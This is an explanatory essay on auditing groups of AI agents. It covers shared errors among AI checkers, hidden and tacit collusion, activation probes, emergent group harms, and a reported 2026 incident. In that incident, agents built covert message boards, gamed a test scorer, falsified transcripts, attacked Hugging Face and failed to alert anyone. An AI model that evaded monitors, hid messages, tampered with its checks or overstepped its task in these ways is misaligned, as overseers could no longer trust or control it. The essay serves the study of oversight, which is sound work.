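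These methods read the models' activations instead of their written answers, so the study also tests whether white-box access makes checkers more independent. It found that the errors were at least as correlated as in the written answers. Both models accepted 13.3% of false claims in writing and 9.1% when the researchers read the verdict from the activations, but the whole improvement came from greater accuracy.

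Gorbett and colleagues offer inspectors a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, an inspector asks two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. The method can't detect a shared error if each model's answers are consistent with one another.

Shared errors also distort the marks that one model gives another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for how accurate those models were. One model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct 71% of the time, but those of a more accurate model from Meta only 67% of the time. Such a judge will be most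 lenient on mistakes it would have made itself, because it doesn't recognise them, and those are the mistakes that most need a separate check.

How the operator combines the verdicts also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote overrules a lone dissenter even when it is right. Drexler's rule that a single critic can stop the dam would prevent this, but it would also produce more false alarms. If ten critics each raise a false alarm on 5% of sound designs, independently of one another, the engineers will have to investigate about 40% of sound designs.

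### One audit for many copies

Identical weights make an inspector's job much easier, because whatever an audit establishes about them holds for every agent that runs them. If an auditor spends a month examining a model's activations for signs of a backdoor, the supermarket chain can use the result in all hundred shops, whereas a hundred different models would need a hundred audits.

The audit's mistakes also carry over to every copy. Suppose a model that passed its audit still has a 1% chance of a secret loyalty. If the chain runs a hundred copies of it, there is a 99% chance that no agent is disloyal and a 1% chance that all of them are. If it runs a hundred different models, each with an independent 1% chance, there is a 63% chance that at least one is disloyal but almost no chance that most are. Copies are therefore safer when one disloyal agent could do the damage alone, while different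 models are safer when the damage takes many agents or when loyal agents can catch disloyal ones.

The online essay *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* applies similar reasoning to takeoff, the period in which AI becomes far more capable than people. If all advanced systems are much alike, whether later ones have the goals their developers intended will depend largely on whether the first one does. Developers would then have to get the first system right, even if progress were slow.

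The advantage of a single audit also shrinks once the copies start work. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that minor changes to an agent's standing instructions can produce consistent differences in behaviour, and warns that agents can pick up drift from the context they inherit. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes behaviour that changes over long use without retraining, as earlier outputs return to the agents through shared memory. In both cases the model's weights still match those the auditor examined, but further training would change the weights too.

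There is little reason to expect copies to become better at checking one another as they drift apart. Nogueira and colleagues found that changing the prompt increased independence far less than changing the model did. After a few months, the chain could have a hundred agents that differ too much for the original audit to cover but still overlook the same faults.

Chen's measurements give a rough idea of the trade-off. On one set of questions, repeated answers from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, against 0.42 for six different models of similar quality. The formula turns these figures into effective numbers of checkers, assuming that the correlations stay the same in larger groups and that the copies haven't drifted:

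| Checkers | Copies: worth | Copies: audits of weights | Different models: worth | Different models: audits of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 3 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.1 | 9 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.3 | 100 |

Neither adding copies nor adding different models comes close to giving a hundred independent checks. More copies add almost nothing after the first few. More models add little after the first nine, and each model still needs its own audit. The extra models must also be good. In Chen's experiments, three different models of similar quality beat three answers from the best model by about 3 percentage points, but groups that mixed strong and weak models usually did worse than their strongest member.

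An operator therefore does better with a few strong models, each running as many copies as the work requires, than with either extreme. It should choose the models by testing which faults they all miss, since brand names are a poor guide. Such testing has limits where failure would be catastrophic. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs. AI checkers present the same difficulty, because joint failures rare enough to be acceptable would hardly ever appear in a test.

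## Can agents coordinate without an auditor seeing it?

Shared errors are accidental. Ten critics may all look for the weakness in a dam and all miss it. Agents that collude, however, are working together against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and may have reason to hide it.

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, gives the example of a platform where agents from competing firms bid for contracts. Suppose the supermarket chain buys its rice this way, and the suppliers' agents want to keep the price up. They could do it in several ways:

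- **Open collusion.** The agents tell one another in plain words who will win this week's order and who will win the next.
- **Steganographic collusion.** The agents make the same agreement, but hide it inside bids and messages that look ordinary. *Steganography* means hiding a message inside other content so that an observer does not notice that a message exists.
- **Tacit collusion.** The agents send no message at all. Each sees the others' prices and expects a price war if it cuts its own, so none of them does.

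An auditor can catch open collusion by reading the agents' messages, if the auditor knows where to find them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a message board the company had never sanctioned. Reading messages helps much less against the other two kinds.

### Hidden messages

Simmons (1984) posed the classic version of this problem in *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter between them and will put both in solitary confinement if he finds anything in code. Encryption would hide the plan but reveal that they have one, so they need to conceal it in letters that look ordinary.

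The standard definition of security here, which Ghanem takes from the cryptographer Christian Cachin, compares two probability distributions. P describes ordinary letters, and Q describes letters with a hidden message inside. If P and Q are identical, the warden can do no better than guess, however clever he is. If they differ, his best test is to flag the letters that are more likely under Q than under P. The share of hidden messages he catches, minus the share of innocent letters he flags, is then

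½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible letters x.

Suppose that 30% of ordinary letters mention the weather, that 40% of letters with a hidden message do, and that they differ in no other way. The formula gives 0.1. A warden who flags every letter about the weather catches 40% of the hidden messages but also flags 30% of the ordinary letters, so a flag is weak evidence about any single letter. But if a prisoner hides a message in every letter, the difference will be plain after a few hundred letters. More letters help the warden unless P and Q are identical.

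The warden also has to know P, which is harder with AI agents than with letters. Ghanem points out that an agent can vary its wording, timing and use of tools, so ordinary behaviour has no fixed pattern. Agents that hide more information generally have to depart further from ordinary behaviour, which may help the auditor detect them. But collusion may not need much information. For example, two yes-or-no signals are enough to indicate which of four suppliers should win an order.

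*Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) defined this threat for language models as agents communicating in a way that others cannot detect. Ghanem also cites 2024 work by Mathew and colleagues, which showed that badly specified training rewards can produce hidden signalling, and that it can persist even when a monitor paraphrases the messages.

### High prices without a message

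Economists have studied tacit collusion, in which competing firms keep prices high without ever meeting, for decades. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 18 that week, but the other then cuts its price too, and both earn 4 a week for the two weeks it takes prices to recover. The seller that undercut earns 26 over the three weeks instead of 30. Both sellers can see, without communicating, that undercutting would earn them less.

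Simple programs can learn to coordinate without communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let programs compete in a simulated market using Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much each choice will earn in the long run. The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a while and then gradually returned to the high price.

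Q-learning needs a long and costly training period, which made some economists doubt that the problem would arise in real markets. Language models don't need that training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and kept notes from one round to the next. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion, price wars or that the competitor was also a computer.

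Prices still rose above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions had a large effect. Agents reminded of long-run profit together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would, and they charged more than agents told that a lower price usually sells more. The results held when the two firms used different pricing algorithms, so diversity alone doesn't prevent tacit collusion. A later version of the paper reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2.

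To find out why the agents priced high, Fish and colleagues reran the market from earlier rounds after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so this worry was at least part of the cause. An auditor reading the notes could easily have missed it, because only 239 of 88,419 sentences contained the phrase "price war" or "pricing war", and wanting to avoid a price war looks like ordinary business sense.

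Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where competition should be fierce because the goods are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs end up charging close to cost in this market. Language-model agents kept prices high when they set a new price every round after seeing the full history of both sellers' prices. When two competing agents instead saw only a summary of the history and chose probabilities for a range of prices every 25 rounds, prices fell towards cost. The two arrangements differ in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

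An agent's pricing also depends on its opponent. In some mixed markets, one agent kept returning to a high price while the other settled just below it, and both stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but they conclude that auditors must examine how sellers deploy their agents as well as the prompts and underlying models. An auditor who tested each agent alone would not see how it responds to a particular rival.

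In a simulation, researchers can detect tacit collusion by comparing the sellers' prices with the competitive price, which they can calculate because they know the costs and the demand. But in a real market, a high price may just mean that rice is scarce. An auditor could test for collusion more directly by adapting the method of Fish and colleagues, which would mean copying the whole market, cutting one seller's price in the copy, and seeing whether the others retaliate. However, the auditor would need working copies of every seller's agent, and sellers that profit from high prices have little reason to provide them.

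### Judging agents by what they do

An auditor can also look at which agents gain. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents cooperative tasks, such as transferring patients between hospitals or dividing up software jobs. Every possible plan has a known score, so the auditor can calculate each agent's *regret*, meaning how much more it could have scored by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. If two suspected agents have an average regret of 1 point and the rest of the team has an average of 4, the pair has an advantage of 3 points. Separately, a language model rates the agents' messages from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

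In their main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models. They gave two agents a private channel without telling them to misuse it, and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public channel. The pair's advantage rose in 11 models, while the rating of the messages rose by a point or more in only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint score, each measure flagged 15 of the 19 models.

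The count of 11 is weak evidence of collusion. If the private channel made no difference, and each model's result were equally likely to go up or down, at least 11 of 19 would go up about a third of the time. The channel also let the pair communicate more, which could help them without any bad intent. In one example from the experiment, an agent uses it to suggest that the two avoid doing the same job. The count of 15 is much harder to explain by chance, which would produce a count at least that high about 1% of the time.

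Comparing agents' messages with their actions is more useful. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose non-collusive actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". In such a case, an auditor who reads only the messages would raise a false alarm, or at least overstate the harm, while one who measures only outcomes would miss the attempt.

An auditor can do this kind of audit without access to the inside of any model, but must know the score of every plan and know in advance which agents to suspect. A supermarket chain may know neither. Most of the teams consisted of copies of one model, so the results are weak evidence about mixed teams.

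### Looking inside the agents

If neither words nor actions reveal collusion, the models' activations might. Researchers have already trained *probes*, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's activations, to detect deception by a single model. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, extended the method to groups:

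1. They ran committees of four agents on 50 invented cases, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. They ran each case once with honest agents, and once with two agents that had secret instructions to push the worse option and a private channel in which to plan.
2. They kept the 36 colluding runs in which both colluders followed the plan, and recorded the activations of each agent at the end of its public statements.
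3. They trained a probe to separate colluders from honest agents. The probe is a list of numbers d that defines a direction among the possible activations. An agent with activations z gets the score s = z · d, and a higher score means that it looks more like a colluder.
4. They combined the four agents' scores or activations into one verdict on the group.

The last step is difficult because an auditor doesn't know which agents are colluding. Four agents can form 11 different groups of two or more, and the number grows quickly with more agents.

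The Peak Suspicion method uses the highest of the four scores. Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. Suppose there are two colluders and the honest agents score about 0. If one colluder scores 4 and the other 0, Peak Suspicion gives 4 and Deception Split gives 2. If both colluders score 2, each method gives 2. Peak Suspicion is therefore good at finding one agent that stands out, but it loses half its signal when the same evidence is spread over two. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the scores. The other two methods each train a further classifier, one on the pattern of the four scores and the other on the activations, sorted by score.

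An auditor has a best test for collusion only when they have one precise description of honest behaviour and one of collusion. Under the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, the auditor calculates how many times more likely the observed scores are under collusion than under honesty, and raises the alarm if the ratio is high enough. No other test with the same rate of false alarms catches more collusion.

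Any subgroup of agents could be colluding, and its signal could be strong or faint. The auditor can calculate the ratio for every possibility and use the largest or the average, but neither is guaranteed to be best in every case. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is, and they think it likely that none exists. The best way to combine scores over time also depends on how the agents collude. Using the highest score so far works better when collusion is rare but blatant, while adding up all the scores works better when it is constant but faint.

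### How well do the probes work?

Blackjack was the hardest test for a reader of transcripts. Two of the four players had privately agreed on a code, and one used ordinary table talk to tell the other when to bet more. Rose and colleagues tested probes trained only on the committees on 20 games with collusion and 20 without. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding game gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best method for each of four open-weight models reached 0.99 to 1.00.

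An auditor has to pick a method before knowing the answers, and may not pick the best one. On GPT-OSS-20B, the smallest of the four models, the five methods scored from 0.40 to 0.99. Activation Alignment scored highest there, but with the Qwen model it did no better than guessing (0.48) on a different set of tasks.

Language models that read the table talk did worse unless they knew what to look for. Claude Sonnet 5, asked only to watch for anything suspicious, flagged all 40 games. When the researchers explained the threat, it caught 19 of the 20 colluding games but also flagged 9 honest ones. Examples from the committee cases, which the probes had learned from, eliminated the false alarms, but it then caught only 11 of the 20. With examples of blackjack collusion, it caught all 20 with no false alarms. The hidden messages were therefore detectable in Cachin's sense, because the text contained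 enough evidence, but the monitor needed the right kind of examples to find it.

The probes did worse on six other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news stories. With Llama-3.1-70B, the model that gave the best results overall, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold that flags 1% of honest runs, it caught only 38% of the colluding ones. If an operator checked 100,000 runs and 100 of them involved collusion, the method would catch 38 of these and flag 999 honest runs, so only about one alarm in 27 would be real.

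Collusion in these tasks was even harder to detect in larger groups. With the Qwen model, the best AUROC fell from 0.88 for two colluders among four agents to 0.64 for two among eight, though detection in blackjack stayed almost perfect. Nobody knows how the method would perform on a thousand agents.

All of these colluders were told to collude, and the probes may partly detect that instruction. Rose and colleagues made the final request identical for every agent, but a colluder's earlier instructions still contained the secret plan, which its activations could reflect. They also checked that a probe could not separate one random half of the honest agents from the other. This makes a general flaw in the data less likely, but it doesn't show whether the probes detect collusion or the instruction to collude.

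Rose and colleagues also tested the probes on collusion that nobody had requested. They used an environment built by Shi and colleagues in which two agents judge each other's work, but a fault prevents them from sending enough of it to check. Some agents approve the work anyway. This happened 229 times in 480 rounds, and an agent mentioned the collusion in its written reasoning in only two of those cases. The best of the five methods reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three were no better than guessing. A small simulation of the July 2026 incident also gave mixed results, and only four agents in it shared a solution.

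The figure of 2 in 229 may overstate how much collusion goes unmentioned. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that some of these agents may simply have judged badly. An agent that approves work carelessly has no collusion to mention. An auditor would want to catch both collusion and carelessness, but they need different remedies.

### Who can grant the access?

The probes need white-box access to every agent while it runs. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, developers have this access to their own models, as does anyone running open-weight models. If a central system runs on such models, its owner can let an auditor examine all of it. Copies within the system might also collude if they can affect one another, but the auditor can run the same probes on every copy.

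A population with one owner can offer the same access if the owner controls the models. A supermarket chain that rents its agents from two AI companies can't, because it never sees the agents' activations. With many owners, the auditor has to persuade all of them, and perhaps their suppliers, to grant access. Ghanem considers this unrealistic because organisations do not let one another see their models' weights, activations or private prompts. An outside monitor can then see only messages, tool calls and timing, and often not all of those.

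An auditor with access to only some of the agents may be unable to examine all those that are colluding. Suppose two of a hundred agents collude, and the auditor can inspect fifty. If every pair is equally likely to be the colluding one, the auditor has about a 25% chance of being able to examine both and about a 25% chance of being able to examine neither. The odds get worse if owners with something to hide are the ones that refuse access.

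Agents with many different owners could still be easy to monitor if the owners all rent the same model, because the developer can run probes on its own servers even when its customers can't. The developer would then act as a central inspector, and the public would have to trust it or find a way to check its work.

Agents that run on different models are also harder to audit. Rose and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of their four models, because a direction in one model's activations has no fixed meaning in another's. Activation Alignment compares agents directly, which makes little sense if their activations have different sizes and meanings. Drexler wanted diverse agents because they would find it harder to collude, but an operator who replaces a hundred copies of one model with a hundred different models will need a hundred probes and will lose some of the tests that compare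 agents.

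## What happened when about 1,200 isolated agents found one another?

In the collusion experiments described so far, researchers set up small groups of agents. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents began coordinating without anyone planning it, and roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart, so the incident tests whether an inspector can rely on agents staying separate.

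Two accounts appeared on 26 August. In one, Wijk and two colleagues studied how the agents behaved and worked together. Two of the three researchers work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published the other account as a blog post and a longer technical report.

### An impossible test and a shared store

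The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve secret data, called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

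OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. Each worked in its own sandbox without internet access. But they all installed software from the same internal store, which let each agent see traces of what the others were doing, although nobody had designed it as a communication channel.

About 95% of the agents involved ran the same research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and its monitors for agents' written reasoning did not cover these tests.

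### The channel that came back

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes several warnings the company had. Agents in training began leaving notes for one another in the store in May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert found that agents taking ExploitGym were using the store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the store. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the store, which also erased the board. Testing resumed on 7 July, when the leaders handling the response still didn't know what the board meant.

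By the next afternoon, agents were exchanging messages by a different route. That night, an agent stuck on an impossible task started the main board by using a request for help as the name of a folder that others could see. This required only the permissions agents needed to install software. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

An inspector who checked on 7 July would have found that the old board was gone, but the agents were not isolated. To verify isolation, an inspector has to rule out every channel the agents could create, including ones nobody has thought of.

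### Dividing the work

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the automatic scorer to check each agent's transcript, the record of its reasoning and actions, and reject any flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts, so hundreds of agents spent days working on a problem that did not exist. This looks like the kind of correlated failure that makes copies poor at checking one another, although the board also helped spread the mistake.

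One agent with a large budget became a coordinator. It assigned others to replace the programs under attack, tamper with the transcripts or interfere with the scorer. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents often passed on parts of their assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

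The agents also developed rules for sharing equipment, including how to call a hold or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted digital signatures to prove who they were. But their coordination was often poor. Some ignored requests to pause, and one announced a risky plan and allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto.

By 13 July, the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. For example, the scorer started only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running, so an agent working alone could learn nothing about it. An agent on the board, however, could arrange for the others to receive information about the scorer after its own run had ended. Some agents risked failing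 their own tasks to take part in such experiments.

The investigators are cautious about how much the group gained overall. They did not test how hard each milestone would be for one agent, and much of the coordination may have been a distraction. During the period studied, the group never found a general way to fool the scorer.

### Why did no agent raise the alarm?

The attack on Hugging Face began as a search for information about the scorer. On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the board. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it.

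Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and another agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered the email manipulative. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent alerted one.

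Drexler wanted arrangements in which a single defector could expose a conspiracy. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none would report it would be 0.99 to the power of 1,200, or about six in a million. But these agents were far from independent, since most ran one model and they read one another's arguments. They also had no obvious way to contact a human, and nobody had assigned them to watch one another. The incident doesn't refute Drexler's proposal, which assigns critics to do that and limits their communication. It does show that a large number of agents can all stay silent about something that many of them recognise as wrong.

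Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, while investigating an alert about a separate breach of its own systems.

### Falsified records

The agents' interest in fooling the scorer also made the transcripts less reliable as evidence. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, about 7%, contained some falsified tool records. These records misstated which command the agent had run or what the command had returned.

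All the falsifications the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise once someone looked. The agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the scorer and very rarely about deceiving people. But the investigators' general search for deception missed the falsified records, and a later search designed to find tampering still missed some known cases. The true share is therefore probably higher than 7%, and more skilful tampering might have left no evidence.

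OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues report that agents did change outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave the researchers. The two accounts conflict unless they refer to different logs. An auditor needs to know which is right, because a transcript is much weaker evidence if the agent it describes can alter it.

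### Six days on site

The investigation was planned to last two days, but OpenAI invited the three investigators back twice, and they spent a total of six days at its offices. They spoke with nine researchers and received the transcripts and about 1.2 million message board entries, most of which were fragments of files.

Many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. This used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's API, or roughly $300 per transcript, and the agents produced well over a thousand pages.

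This was the public model that had taken part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. They did find ordinary errors. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials and a misleading description to submit malicious code. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but they could not have covered so much material in the time without AI help.

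The choice of transcripts mattered too. OpenAI had selected the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, and these contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators had asked for broader data, and on their third visit OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the board. The investigators did not discover that agents had falsified records until they had this larger set. They would have missed it if they had stopped after the planned two days.

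To check how complete the larger set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent behind each one. They identified the agent for 99, though for six they could not find the exact action that produced the message. With one miss in 100, nearly 5% of all messages could still have come from agents outside the set. The check also can't detect agents that used only other channels. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the store, and the investigators found a little more outside the store.

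### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the company's safeguards worked, or the later breach of its own systems. The investigators couldn't run the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, and allowed them to quote only 30 passages of raw reasoning, though they had chosen over 100. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

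*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics thought these terms left OpenAI with too much control. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the work to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups such as METR need OpenAI's goodwill to keep their access. He called for dozens of fully independent investigators with as much time as they need.

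Wijk and colleagues acknowledge they worried that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. They also praise OpenAI for answering questions and providing more data. The extra visits and transcripts greatly improved the investigation, but OpenAI could have refused them.

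### A second board, seen from outside

In late August, researchers from the Nightingale Collective found another message board while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen described it in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (September 2026). Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that this time the agents had been working on a web-research test with supposedly controlled internet access. They had taken over DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers that anyone could edit.

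The researchers told Reuters that they found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on the site. The agents used 3,700 names over six weeks, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. They shared test answers and discussed how to get round their restrictions and impersonate the site's moderators. When moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent left the others instructions on a backup page.

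The Nightingale researchers had the posts but not the agents' reasoning or a record of their other actions, so they could not tell exactly what the agents had done. They also had to infer from clues who ran the agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, and Nolan reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI addresses came to the site. By contrast, investigators inside OpenAI had been able to trace almost any message on the July board to a particular agent.

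OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own after Reuters published the findings. It called the episode a case of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, said the industry has no standard for reporting such incidents, and promised a reporting framework. It also told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to the attack on Hugging Face. Within days, independent researchers had found apparent OpenAI agents on at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). One researcher told Reuters that all estimates of the extent were incomplete.

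### How far does the case generalise?

OpenAI calls the July incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, very persistent agents and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. The impossible tasks clearly mattered, because agents with solvable ones had less reason to look for help. But the wiki agents were taking a different kind of test, which suggests that broken hacking tasks aren't the only trigger. Both cases come from one developer, whose training may have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI found that serious unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and thinks this came from training agents to work together. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, but did not investigate them.

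The missing safeguards also make the case weaker evidence about agents in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its production instructions and software can make agents over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure in ExploitGym tests. It also says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, though this may overstate how well they work, since OpenAI has improved its monitoring with hindsight. But a small rate per agent can still be a problem in a large population, because one agent can open a channel for all the others. Suppose one agent in 1,000 would open such a channel, and safeguards cut this to one in 100,000. If 30,000 agents run independently, there is still about a 26% chance that at least one of them opens a channel.

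The July agents were almost all copies of one model under one owner, so the incident provides little evidence about populations with many different models or owners. It is at least as much a warning about central systems. A central system's many copies count as one system only while they stay as isolated from one another as OpenAI thought its agents were on 7 July.

The investigators could reconstruct most of what happened because one company held the logs and the agents wrote in plain, though very compressed, text. People found this text hard to follow without context, but other agents often seemed to understand it at once, perhaps because they ran the same model on similar tasks. Agents that hid their messages would have been much harder to trace. The agents also made no apparent attempt to disguise their written reasoning, which gave the investigators their best evidence of motive. Written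 reasoning may become less useful as evidence, because Nolan reports that it revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour in OpenAI's tests of its next model, Astra.

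## Can every agent pass its audit and the group still fail?

Many of the agents in the July incident did things an auditor would count as failures in any single agent. But a group can also cause harm when each member does its job properly. Suppose the supermarket chain has one agent that reads confidential contracts with suppliers and writes summaries of them to a shared folder. Another agent cannot open the contracts, but posts material from the folder on the chain's website. Together they can publish a confidential price that neither could publish alone, without either intending to. This is *emergent behaviour*, meaning group behaviour that an inspector cannot see by examining the members one at a time.

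### Harmless abilities that combine

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes such cases with a list of abilities and a list of rules. Each rule states that anyone who has certain abilities can also gain another. To find everything an agent can reach, an inspector starts with its own abilities and applies the rules until nothing new appears. The smallest failure needs only three abilities and one rule, which is that a and b together give f, where f is forbidden:

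1. The first agent has only a. The rule also needs b, so the agent can reach nothing new and passes.
2. The second agent has only b, and passes for the same reason.
3. The pair has both a and b, so the rule applies and the pair reaches f.

This failure can happen only if some rule requires more than one ability. If every rule required just one, anything the pair could reach would follow from an ability that one of the agents already had. That agent could reach it alone, so an inspector who tested the agents separately would find it.

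Spera grants that the counterexample is deliberately minimal and that the idea is old. Security engineers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions that are harmless on their own. To see how common such rules are in AI systems, Spera examined 900 records of tasks from public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several abilities at once. The structure is therefore common in ordinary work, but this figure doesn't measure how often it leads to anything forbidden.

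The model also assumes that agents pool their abilities freely and never lose them. Real agents need a channel between them to combine abilities, and one has to produce something the other can use. The supermarket chain could break the connection by having a person approve whatever goes into the shared folder. So Spera's theorem shows that separate audits cannot guarantee a safe group, but not how likely a group is to fail.

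People have already exploited this weakness. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a hacking group that used Claude for espionage. The hackers had Claude split the campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave these to separate Claude agents. An auditor watching one of those agents would have seen a reasonable request and a reasonable answer.

A test of the whole group would give the agents their real tools and shared files, then check whether a confidential price can reach the website. This could reveal a dangerous combination that nobody had thought to write a rule against, though there may be far too many combinations to try them all.

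### Whose job was it?

A group can also fail because no member takes responsibility for the result. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks in which business goals conflict with ethics. Ten of the tasks called for a consultant's proposal and were based on real cases of American regulators taking action against companies.

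In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from consumer loans. A single agent running Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory lending, and suggested financial health programmes instead. A team of agents running the same model proposed finding customers in low-income postcodes and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. Shen and colleagues report ethics scores of 1.0 for the single agent and 0.35 for the team, on a scale from 0 to 1.

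Another AI model gave these scores, but people who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' work less ethical, scoring it 0.38 on average, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work. Single agents refused more often, but that explains only about a fifth of the gap. The transcripts suggest other causes. Agents with narrow jobs, such as searching the web, did them without considering the whole proposal. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but others ignored them and later left them out of the conversation.

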